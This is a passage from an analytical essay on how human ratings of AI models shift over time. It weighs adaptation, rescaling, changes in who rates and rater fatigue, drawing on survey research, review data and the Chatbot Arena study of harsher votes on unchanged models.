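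Both groups of patients rated their own disease more highly than healthy people did, and ranked it higher among the 25 situations. They rated the other group's disease no differently than healthy people did. All three groups also gave similar average ratings across the whole list and used a similar range of scores. Lacey and colleagues concluded that rescaling couldn't explain why patients and healthy people disagreed.

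This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use numbers, but it doesn't show that the patients' feelings had adapted. They may have known more about living with the disease than healthy people did. The design could also have suppressed rescaling, because rating both dandruff and paralysis gave everyone in the study the same two extremes to keep in mind. People who rate only their own lives have to come up with the extremes themselves. The study also compared different groups at one time, so it couldn't detect a change in anyone's scale over the years.

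Building on a model by Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, Fabian argues that a survey respondent has to decide what to consider, how to weigh it, and how to fit the result into a few numbered boxes. Someone who thinks mainly about their business in one survey and their family in the next may give scores that aren't comparable. Because the scale is limited, a person who has gone from 7 to 8 and expects life to keep improving may also save 9 and 10 for later and keep answering 8 even as their satisfaction rises.

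His model also allows rescaling and a real change in satisfaction to happen together. A person in lockdown who makes a habit of feeling grateful for good health may start to judge life by a more modest standard, and this change in the scale can itself make the person feel better. The two changes then have the same cause, and no method could assign the whole effect to one or the other.

To look for rescaling directly, Fabian asked 278 master's students and 1,050 Australian adults to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also gave a score for their satisfaction now and the score they would have given ten years earlier. Some drew a large rise or fall but gave nearly the same score for both dates, and others drew a line that rose while their scores fell, or the reverse. These two groups made up 13.6% of the sample. Fabian argues that poor memory can't easily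 explain the mismatch, because it should affect the line and the scores alike.

The figure probably overestimates rescaling. More than half of these people qualified only because their line and scores moved in opposite directions, and the definition set no minimum size for either movement. Fabian notes that people's life satisfaction scores are only moderately consistent even when researchers repeat the question within two weeks, so some small reversals are likely by chance. Without the people who qualified only through a reversal, the share is 6.2%.

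### Asking people to score the past again

Another approach is to have people score an earlier period by their present standard. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a 1970s study in which George Howard and colleagues tested whether a communication course changed how dogmatic people thought they were. They found that the course had changed people's standard for dogmatism, so scores from before and after were not comparable. This work led to the "then-test", which asks people at the end to score how they were at the start. If they remember accurately, any gap between that score and the one they gave at the start reflects a change in the scale.

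The then-test's obvious weakness is that it relies on memory. Fabian describes an experiment in which students took a study-skills course that had no measurable effect. Students who rated their skills 6 out of 10 both before and after the course remembered having been a 4 beforehand. They seem to have assumed that the course had helped and inferred that they must have started lower. A researcher using a then-test would have mistaken this error for two points of rescaling.

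Prati and Senik adapted the then-test to reconstruct satisfaction over time. The simplest example is Ukraine, where people rated their lives at 4.66 on average in 2018, on the ladder from 0 to 10, and at 4.67 in 2023, during the Russian invasion. The 2023 survey also asked people where they had stood five years earlier, and the average answer was 6.56.

People rated their lives in 2018 twice, once at the time and once from memory on the 2023 scale. Prati and Senik raise the remembered score to 6.68 because they estimate that people remember their past satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they reported it. The same life therefore scores 4.66 on the 2018 scale and 6.68 on the 2023 scale.

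The next step is to convert the 2023 score to the 2018 scale. The scale may have slid up or down, or it may have stretched or shrunk, and one pair of scores isn't enough to measure both. Prati and Senik therefore calculate each case separately. If the whole scale slid, then

satisfaction in 2023 = 4.67 − (6.68 − 4.66) = 2.65.

If the bottom of the scale stayed fixed and the rest shrank, then

satisfaction in 2023 = 4.67 × (4.66 / 6.68) = 3.26.

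(The published formula for a sliding scale adds the memory correction, while this calculation subtracts it, but the published tables match this calculation.) Either way, satisfaction fell a lot even though the average stayed at 4.7. Some of the fall may come from a change in who answered, since the two surveys had different respondents and the war had driven millions from their homes.

For the United States, Prati and Senik divided the surveys into ten five-year periods and linked each to the one before. Americans usually remembered the past as worse than they had reported it, so the corrections were upward. On the 1959 scale, average satisfaction rose from 6.6 to 12.7 by 2008 if the scale slid, or to 17.2 if it stretched. Prati and Senik treat these figures as what follows if people rescale and never adapt, and warn against concluding that happiness more than doubled. Taken literally, the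 figures would mean that the average American in 2008 was living well beyond what people in 1959 considered the best possible life.

### How much depends on memory

The figure of 0.12 comes from a survey that asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives twice, two weeks apart. The second time, they also rated their lives as of two weeks earlier. Prati and Senik assumed that nobody's scale moves much in two weeks, so they attributed any gap between the original and recalled ratings to memory error. They then applied the same correction to memories from five years back.

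To justify this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found that the average error was about the same for both. But people can look up or work out their income, and the test went back only two years, not five. Someone who believes that life generally improves might misremember their satisfaction from two weeks ago only slightly, but their satisfaction from five years ago by a lot. The error also varies between populations. In a similar two-week study, it was 0.13 points in Western countries but around 0.45 in South Africa.

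The American result is sensitive to this assumption. In the sliding-scale version, remembered scores were on average 0.74 points below the originals at each five-year step. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of this gap to memory and the rest to rescaling. If memory accounted for the full gap, the reconstructed line would end at 7.1, the same as the reported scores. They tested memory errors of up to 0.6 points and reconstructed satisfaction still rose, but with an error of 0.6 the sliding-scale version would reach only about 8.4.

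A general belief in progress can't explain the Ukrainian result, because Ukrainians remembered the past as better than they had reported it. It also doesn't easily explain how Germans remembered 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Looking back in 2022, they scored that year 1.11 points lower than they had at the time (6.58 against 7.69), but lowered their scores for each of the three years before it by less than half a point. However, people may also be making the study-skills mistake, assuming that a war or a lockdown must have changed how they felt and adjusting their memories to match.

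Prati and Senik also checked whether their corrected measure tracks people's lives better than ordinary scores do. In a British sample of 990 people, changes in ordinary scores correlated at 0.34 with people's own sense of whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. Changes in the corrected measure correlated at 0.53 or 0.60, depending on the version. In German data, events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.5% to 2.2% of the variation in corrected changes, compared with 1.1% for ordinary changes.

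These checks are less independent than they look. In the sliding-scale version, the corrected change from one year to the next is today's score minus the remembered score, with a small adjustment for memory. This change should agree with the same person's answer, in the same survey, about whether they feel better or worse, even if both rest on the same faulty memory. Someone who has just lost a job may also infer that last year was happier, which would strengthen the link between the corrected change and life events.

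Even if people remembered their past circumstances perfectly, their ratings wouldn't show which account is right. In Easterlin's view, people rate their past by judging how they used to live against today's aspirations, rather than by recalling how they felt. On that reading, Ukrainians' expectations fell with the war, so they felt about as satisfied in 2023 as in 2018, and they rated peacetime 6.56 in retrospect because they now expected much less. On the rescaling reading, they felt much worse in 2023 but scored more generously. Both readings fit all three numbers, so Prati and Senik call them "observationally equivalent". They think that both processes probably operate and that the truth lies somewhere between the reported scores and their reconstruction.

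They also asked the Americans in their two-week survey whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years. It had risen for 42%, fallen for 20% and stayed the same for 38%. Many people evidently notice the top of the ladder moving, but adaptation through rising aspirations would also raise their idea of the best possible life.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on memory

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, avoids relying on memory by comparing how much life events change people's scores over time. If losing a job reduces satisfaction by the same amount in every decade, but the scale stretches so that each point covers more satisfaction, it should lower scores by fewer points in later decades. Harrison examined about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022, covering unemployment, the death of a spouse and three relationship events. The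 average effect on scores fell by about 35%. If stretching caused the whole decline, a point now covers about 1.5 times as much satisfaction as it did at the start (1 / 0.65).

This evidence helps separate the accounts. In the simple model, a higher reference point lowers the score equally before and after a job loss, so the size of the drop doesn't change, whereas stretching the scale makes the drop smaller. But the events themselves may have become easier to bear, which would also make the drops smaller. Harrison adjusted for people's age and for how common each event was, since unemployment may hurt less where many others are out of work. These adjustments could still miss other changes, such as in attitudes to separation. The method also can't detect a scale that slides without stretching.

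Scales may stay fairly steady. Plant (2020) argues in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that survey respondents want to be understood, so they try to use the scale as they expect everyone else to. The natural choice is to let the ends stand for the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice, with equal steps between. If respondents do this, scores should be broadly comparable, and Plant finds that the limited evidence supports this.

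The same convention could cause rescaling when people rate AI. The happiest life anyone leads may not change much in five years, but the best answer a chatbot can give has improved enormously. A rater who sensibly reserves the top score for the best answers available would have to keep moving the scale.

### What each account means for approval of AI

Votes on some unchanged AI models have become harsher, and either adaptation or rescaling could explain this. Under adaptation, people enjoy the same answer less than they used to. The lower rating accurately reflects their satisfaction, and a rating from last year overstates how much the answer would please them today. A better answer would please them more, although some of that gain might also fade.

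Under rescaling, people are as satisfied with an answer as before but rate it more strictly. A thumbs-up last year and a thumbs-down this year can reflect the same satisfaction, and a developer who interprets the change as growing displeasure will try to correct a decline that didn't happen. Similarly, if the assistant has been improving, steady ratings can hide rising satisfaction.

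## Changes in who rates and in the rater's state

Adaptation and rescaling both happen within a person. The average rating can also change when no individual rater does, because different people are giving the ratings. A person's ratings can shift within a morning because they get tired, or within two days because they reconsider, without any lasting change in what they expect from an AI.

### Early enthusiasts and later arrivals

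The classic evidence on changing raters comes from books, which are useful here because the text of a hardback doesn't change after publication. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, tracked the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardbacks. The running average fell significantly for 71% of them and rose for 18%. Across all the books, the best-fitting curve was

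average rating after T weeks = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156T)

which starts at 4.31 stars and covers half the remaining distance to 3.89 every four and a half weeks. The running average includes all the early reviews, so the new reviews must have been lower still.

Li and Hitt's explanation is that an author's fans buy first. In their model, x is how much a reader likes what they can see before buying, such as the author's name, and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reader discovers the book's quality, q, only by reading it. If only readers with x above a threshold m buy at first, their ratings exceed the average reader's opinion by

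bias = ρ × (σ_q / σ_x) × m/2

where ρ is the correlation between x and q, and σ_q and σ_x are their standard deviations. Suppose the keenest 40% buy (m = 0.6), ρ is 0.5 and σ_q is 0.2. Since σ_x is about 0.29, the bias is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.4 stars on a five-star scale. Every review is honest, and the bias shrinks as less keen readers start buying.

They couldn't measure ρ directly, so they used the number of hardbacks the author had already published, assuming that established authors have more fans. Ratings were more likely to fall for these authors' books, as expected. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends or publisher, made almost no difference. For 427 books, the average rating also dipped below its long-run level before recovering, as it would if fans' praise had persuaded people to buy a book that didn't suit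 them.

A change in who reads a book can't explain all of the decline in its ratings. Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separated the time a book had been available from a review's place in the sequence. Once they controlled for the calendar date, ratings rose the longer a book had been available, which suggests that some of the decline in earlier studies was a general fall in ratings over those years. But each rating was still lower, on average, than the one before it, even after they controlled for time, the book and the reviewer. Harsher reviewers arriving later wouldn't produce that result, because the reviewer control removes each person's usual harshness. Godes and Silva found some support for the idea that a long list of reviews from very different people makes it harder to judge which to trust, so more buyers choose badly.

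The mix of raters can change within a week. Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, examined 400 million reviews on 33 platforms and found lower ratings at weekends on 26 of them. The share of five-star ratings was 3% lower in relative terms, and the share of ratings from one to three stars was 6% higher. On most platforms, this was mainly because different people write reviews at weekends. A company that compares one chatbot's weekday feedback with another's weekend feedback could therefore mistake a difference in raters for a difference in the chatbots.

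The effect could be much larger for a new AI product, whose first users may be enthusiasts. Suppose an assistant never changes and has two kinds of raters, all of whom rate equally often. Lenient raters approve of 90% of the answers they rate, and strict raters approve of 60%.

| Period | Lenient raters | Strict raters | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 800 | 200 | 84% |
| One year later | 200 | 800 | 66% |
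| After half the strict raters leave | 200 | 400 | 70% |

Approval falls by 18 points and then recovers by four, although no one's standard has changed and the assistant has not improved. The recovery occurs only because the users who liked the assistant least have left. Tracking the same people over time would reveal this. Chen and colleagues ran such a check on voters at Chatbot Arena, the site that collected the blind votes on unchanged models.

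### Who bothers to click

Most users never rate an answer. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. The sample excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so casual users may click at a different rate.

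When so few people click, small changes in their willingness to do so have a large effect. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy users, who press thumbs-up on 0.5% of the satisfying answers and thumbs-down on 1% of the others. The overall click rate is then 0.6%, as at Google, and the measured approval rate is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0) ≈ 67%.

If satisfied users get bored with the button and click on only 0.4% of the answers they like, approval falls to 62%, even though satisfaction is still 80%. The only other sign of the change is a drop in the overall click rate from 0.60% to 0.52%.

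Changes in who rates could explain shifts of the size seen in real approval rates. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which describes the people who leave thumbs feedback as a self-selected group, reports that thumbs-up made up 75.7% of ratings of the Claude assistant in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. In the example, satisfied users' click rate would only have to drop from 0.50% to 0.45% to cause a fall of about that size. The two monthly figures can't show whether people's standards, the raters or the assistant changed.

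The method of collecting feedback also affects whose reactions are recorded. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and classed about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) similarly reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation. Yet about three-quarters of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for Claude were positive. An AI developer who replaced thumbs ratings with typed reactions would probably see measured approval fall sharply, even if users were just as happy.

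Even a biased selection of ratings can be informative. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) models eBay, where buyers may be reluctant to share bad experiences. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But buyers are less likely to rate a seller's later transactions, so the selection of ratings can change over time.

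Unhappy users can also stop giving feedback by leaving altogether. Nam and colleagues compared developers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Those who didn't return had been more negative, but the correlation was only 0.15, and developers stop using a tool for many other reasons. This is weak evidence that departures would raise the average rating, though it matches the direction shown in the table.

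New users may bring different expectations. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 AI chat users, mostly from online technology communities. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. If that gap is accurate, raising the share of switchers among ChatGPT's users from 10% to 30% would lower its average rating by 0.27 points. Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to habit and attachment to the first tool. Part of it may also arise because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had already left.

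### One rater over minutes and days

Tiredness can change judgements within a single work session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

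These trends are in accuracy rather than approval, and the nine labellers were selected because their accuracy had declined. Rest may also reverse the effect. If annotators work the same hours every month, tiredness lowers the quality of the data but doesn't cause drift from month to month. It would cause drift if a vendor lengthened their shifts.

Scores can also fall during a conversation. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had seven students talk to an AI health coach and rate its replies from one to five stars. Across 280 rated turns, the average rating fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onward.

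This too is a trend, but the replies also changed. The coach used tools such as web search in 70% of turns at its peak and in 26% of late turns. Replies that involved tools got lower ratings on average (4.02 against 4.38), so the drop in tool use should, if anything, have raised the late scores. But AI systems can also perform worse as conversations get longer, and seven students are too few to separate the effect of worse replies from that of less patient raters.

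People can change their rating of a chatbot conversation after a day or two. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompted people to rate a conversation when it ended and again when they later received an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 conversations and rose in eight, with an average drop of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045).

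Some participants had learned more between the two ratings. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. In such a case, the second rating is a delayed judgement made with better information, so it doesn't show that the person's standard has risen.

The result is fragile. Trust was the only one of five measured qualities to change significantly, and even if none had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The second form asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have prompted them to look for faults. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

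Even if trust reliably falls after two days, a developer who always collects ratings immediately would see no trend, because both years' ratings would be too high by a similar amount. A trend would appear only if the developer switched from immediate to delayed ratings partway through.

Other repeat ratings are simply inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI replies, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

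The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, the content gave people no real basis for a preference. They measured the size of each gap but not its direction, so the figures can't show whether later scores tended to be lower.

Inconsistency can still cause drift if the mix of annotators changes. In the researchers' harm-rating data, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, so the average would fall by about 2.6 points if that group grew from 50% to 70% of the panel. Screening by background wouldn't prevent this, because annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted their consistency.

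### When raters share the same strain

Most of these influences differ from one rater to the next, but annotators who work for the same vendor may have the same deadlines or spend the same weeks reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such conditions could change what annotators prefer. They extend the Bradley–Terry formula so that each answer's score depends on the rater's state s, which covers mood, attention and self-control:

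P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r_A,s − r_B,s).

The reward model learns from annotators' choice probabilities, averaged over all the states in the data. Suppose annotators choose a plain, accurate answer over a warmly reassuring one 60% of the time when calm and 40% when under strain. If they make 20% of their judgements under strain, they choose the accurate answer 56% of the time overall. If they make 60% of their judgements under strain, they choose it 48% of the time, which reverses the majority preference. Leniency would cancel out of a comparison, but strain in this example wouldn't, because it changes how annotators value one answer relative to the other.

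If most annotators were under strain for months, collecting more judgements wouldn't correct the resulting shift in their ratings. Shared conditions also make judgements correlated, so each new one adds less information. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 judgements would estimate the average only about as precisely as 20 independent ones. Quality checks that look for disagreement would miss the shift, because the annotators' ratings would have moved together.

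Nobody has yet measured how psychological strain on raters affects preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, and note that most public evidence of such strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with much less from people who compare AI answers. The available datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and they usually lack records of workload, breaks and what each person had read beforehand. Without those records, a researcher who found a shift in preferences could easily mistake the effects of strain for a change in what people want.

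## How verdicts on unchanged AI models have moved

The largest test of whether people have become harsher judges of AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad" before learning which models wrote them. A "both are bad" vote is an absolute rating, unlike a vote for the left or right answer, which only compares the two.

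Chen and colleagues used these votes to examine the common complaint that ChatGPT and other assistants are getting "dumber". People might complain because the models changed or because their own expectations rose. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared fixed versions of two models.

### Finding models that stayed the same

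A company can replace the model behind a product name without telling anyone, so Chen and colleagues checked all 129 models on the site. They kept 33 that developers publish as fixed, dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 open-weight models, whose developers had released a single public copy of the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They excluded the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because those names could refer to different models at different times. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

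Even a fixed model can answer differently if its host changes its hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. The public records give the length of each answer but not its text, so the researchers checked whether lengths had changed over time. Of the 40 models with enough data, only eight passed a strict test for steady length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, grew about 6% longer each month. Either its host had changed a setting or people had started asking for things that need longer answers. We can therefore be more confident that the models stayed the same than that their answers did.

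### Comparing each pair with itself

The rejection rate for the whole site would be misleading, because the site keeps adding new models and retiring old ones. Suppose voters reject both answers from a stronger pair of models 10% of the time in January and 12% in February, and both answers from a weaker pair 30% of the time in January and 32% in February. If the site shows only the stronger pair in January and only the weaker pair in February, the overall rate rises from 10% to 32%, although voters have become only two percentage points more likely to reject each pair.

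Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = pair's baseline + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change. The estimated β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The average rejection rate was 17.1%. For 2024 alone, when voters cast 92% of the votes, the rise was 1.91 points a month.

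Few pairs stayed on the site for long, and half of the votes were on pairs whose votes spanned about two months or less, so the long-run trend comes from linking many short, overlapping records. For pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

The fourteen pairs whose rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3% each had at least 50 votes in both an early period (May to October 2023) and a late one (February to August 2024). All fourteen were rejected more often in the late period. The late votes came 5.3 months after the early ones on average, so the overall rise was about 1.5 percentage points a month. This estimate doesn't depend on the regression.

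The researchers convert their main estimate to about 21 points a year, which is probably too high for the period as a whole. When they estimated each month separately, rejections of the same pairs were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 14 points a year.

### Harsher verdicts but a steady ranking

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that share could plausibly have moved by up to 1.9 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

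The simple model of a rating predicts that the stronger model's share of decisive votes will stay flat, because a higher standard counts equally against both answers. But the share also depends on which votes turn into rejections. Suppose the stronger model wins 66 of 100 decisive votes, and 20 of those 100 votes later become "both are bad". If the stronger model had won 13 of the 20, its share of the remaining 80 is still 66%. If it had won only 10, its share rises to 70%, even though nobody's preference between the answers has changed. The flat trend on Arena suggests that the votes that became rejections were much like those that didn't.

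Comparisons were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell as far as 9.4 points below its May level during the first months of the data, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Those first months had few votes, covering a small set of early models. Still, voters may have become less attentive, or some of the stronger models may have started giving worse answers. The evidence that people's comparisons held steady while their standards rose therefore comes mainly from 2024.

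### Harder questions, changed settings and new buttons

Adjusting for changes in the prompts reduced the rise in rejections only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The adjustment was needed because harder questions could have produced more bad answers without people becoming any stricter. It covered each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for features such as complexity and creativity. A single AI model had applied those labels to every prompt by the same criteria. Rejections also rose in each of the seven most common languages.

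However, none of the records include the text of the prompts. Voters may have learned which trick questions defeat AI models without the labels showing it. The recorded differences explained about 2% of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculated that hidden differences as closely linked to the trend as the recorded ones would have to raise the total explained share to 23% to remove the rise entirely. Hidden differences could still account for part of the rise.

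The data include a group of prompts that many people submitted, which is the closest thing to a repeated question. Rejections in this group rose by 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the result is also compatible with no rise.

The researchers repeated the analysis for narrower groups to check whether hosts had changed how they ran the models. The last column of the table shows each monthly rise divided by that group's average rejection rate.

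| Votes included | Monthly rise (points) | Average rejection rate | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Models with steady answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Pairs with six months of votes or more | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

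The rejection rate rose less among models with steady answer length, but voters rejected those models less often to begin with. Relative to their average rejection rate, the rise was about the same as elsewhere, so the smaller rise doesn't by itself show that changed settings caused part of the main result. The rise is only roughly proportional to the average, since the same calculation gives 12% for the strongest third of pairs and 8% for the weakest.

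Redesigns of the voting page could also have raised rejections by making "both are bad" easier to click. The site's public code shows 56 changes to the page over the period, eleven of them large. If redesigns were responsible, rejections should have jumped after each one and then levelled off. The jumps at the large changes averaged 1.6 points in either direction, no bigger than those at 36 comparison dates. Rejections also rose between redesigns, but the estimated rise was 2.61 points a month between the large changes and 1.03 points a month between all 56, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

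Gradually rising standards are a weaker explanation for two sudden jumps. Rejections of unchanged pairs rose by about 5 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared on the site in May 2024, and by another 8.7 points on 7 August, when a new version of ChatGPT arrived and daily votes increased from about 5,800 to 7,500. People's expectations probably don't change that much overnight. An influx of visitors with different questions or habits seems more likely, at least in August. Dropping the last week of data reduces the overall rise to 1.56 points a month, so most of the trend doesn't depend on that week.

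### Whether the same people became harsher

Ratings of books often fall because later readers are less enthusiastic than the author's fans, who read them first. To test whether a similar change in voters explained their result, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters over time. Among the 24,508 they could follow for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter test, they compared votes that the same voter cast on the same pair more than a month apart. There were only 11,642 such votes, and rejections rose by 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68).

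Part of the change may come from practice at judging answers. After the researchers adjusted for how many votes each person had already cast, the 1.90-point rise fell to 1.50. In any given month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. Voting may make people stricter, or strict people may be more likely to keep voting.

Later newcomers were harsher too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than those who arrived in May 2023. The August group had no recorded practice on the site, so they may have brought a higher standard from using AI elsewhere. They may also have differed from the early visitors in other ways, but that wouldn't explain why individual voters became harsher.

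Both tests are weakened by the site's practice of identifying voters by network address. Colleagues who share an office connection can look like one voter, so a change in which of them votes would look like a change of mind. Someone who returns from a new address looks like a newcomer, so some of the "first" votes probably came from experienced voters. These errors make the split between old and new voters less reliable, but they don't explain why both groups moved in the same direction.

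The researchers also checked whether people judge more harshly right after seeing a very good answer. The site chooses which models a voter sees, so this is close to a natural experiment. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to reject the next pair. For every 100 rating points of extra strength, the chance of rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, it fell by 0.25 percentage points, so voters were slightly milder after a strong model.

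This is evidence that one brilliant reply does not make the next ordinary one disappointing, at least within a few votes. It fits adaptation-level theory better, since a standard built from long experience should hardly move after one more answer. However, the test covers only people who stayed to vote again.

### A higher standard or a closer look

A voter can reject more answers without raising their standard. Suppose someone accepts any answer they rate at least 6 out of 10, and they rate one answer 6.5. A year later, they may reject the same answer because they now require a 7. Or they may still require only a 6 but now notice an invented reference and lower their rating to 5.5. In either case, they vote "both are bad" if the other answer is no better. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of voter "pickier" and can't tell them apart.

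If people have raised their standard, an old acceptance was correct by the standard of its time. But if they have become better at spotting mistakes, some old acceptances were wrong even then, and the newer votes are better data for a developer. The simple model of a rating excludes this second possibility because in it raters see an answer's true quality. Chen and colleagues suggest testing for it with answers that contain known flaws.

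The votes also don't show why people became pickier. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over the period, so any other steady change would fit the data equally well. For example, people might have lost their initial excitement about chatbots or started relying on them for more important work. The researchers had no record of which other AI systems each voter had used.

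People who choose to compare anonymous chatbots are also unlikely to be typical users, and the data end in August 2024. AI models have improved a lot since then, but nobody has shown whether people's standards kept rising at the same pace.

### Why the overall rejection rate hardly changed

Although voters became much harsher towards unchanged models, the rejection rate for the whole site was nearly the same in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%). The models had improved greatly in between. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. About 80% of model appearances in August 2024 were by models stronger than any on the site in May 2023.

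Harsher voting and better models nearly cancelled each other out. The rate at which voters rejected both answers rose by 17.8 points for the same pairs but by only 1.2 points overall, so better models must have lowered the overall rate by about 16.6 points. If voters had kept their May 2023 standards, they would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time in August 2024 (20.6 − 17.8). This assumes that voters became harsher by the same amount towards every pair, which is roughly true of the strongest and weakest thirds. Anything from almost zero to 8% is plausible.

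Chen and colleagues compare this to the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to every improvement. The comparison works for the start and end of the period, but in between, the monthly rejection rate fell as low as 13.8%, so for a time the models improved faster than voters' standards rose. Nothing in the data suggests that standards must always catch up.

### Rising approval of ChatGPT and Claude

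People's approval of the assistants they use has gone up, according to data from two companies. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analysed a large sample of conversations with OpenAI's assistant, dating from May 2024 to July 2025 according to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* An automated classifier labelled each interaction as good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, so their share, excluding unknowns, rose from about 75% to a little over 80%.

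The labels are a weak measure of satisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations. Human annotators agreed about which interactions had gone well only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.13. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two annotators would agree on 60% of labels by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they actually agree on about 65%.

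Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) report in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* that the classifier also showed only "marginal agreement" with human ratings of satisfaction. Their own experiment suggests that text does reveal something about satisfaction. Participants rated their own conversations with an assistant, and a language model then read the transcripts and predicted which of two conversations had the higher rating. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

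An unreliable classifier can still detect a trend across very many conversations, provided it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Random mistakes would make a real improvement look smaller than it was. A change in how users write could produce a misleading rise, for example if they started thanking ChatGPT more often for equally good answers.

People have also changed what they use ChatGPT for. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. National Review quotes their finding that requests for information or advice ("asking") grew faster than requests to produce something ("doing"). "Asking" messages also scored higher, both in users' direct feedback and on the classifier. Some of the rise may therefore have come from people using ChatGPT more for things it already did well.

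A change in topics probably can't explain the whole rise in the share of good interactions from 75% to 80%. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by 2.7 to 1 for technical help (about 73% good) and by more than 7 to 1 for self-expression (about 88% good). For topics alone to produce the rise, about a third of the labelled conversations would have to switch from technical help to self-expression. That is implausible, because Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression makes up only a small share of use.

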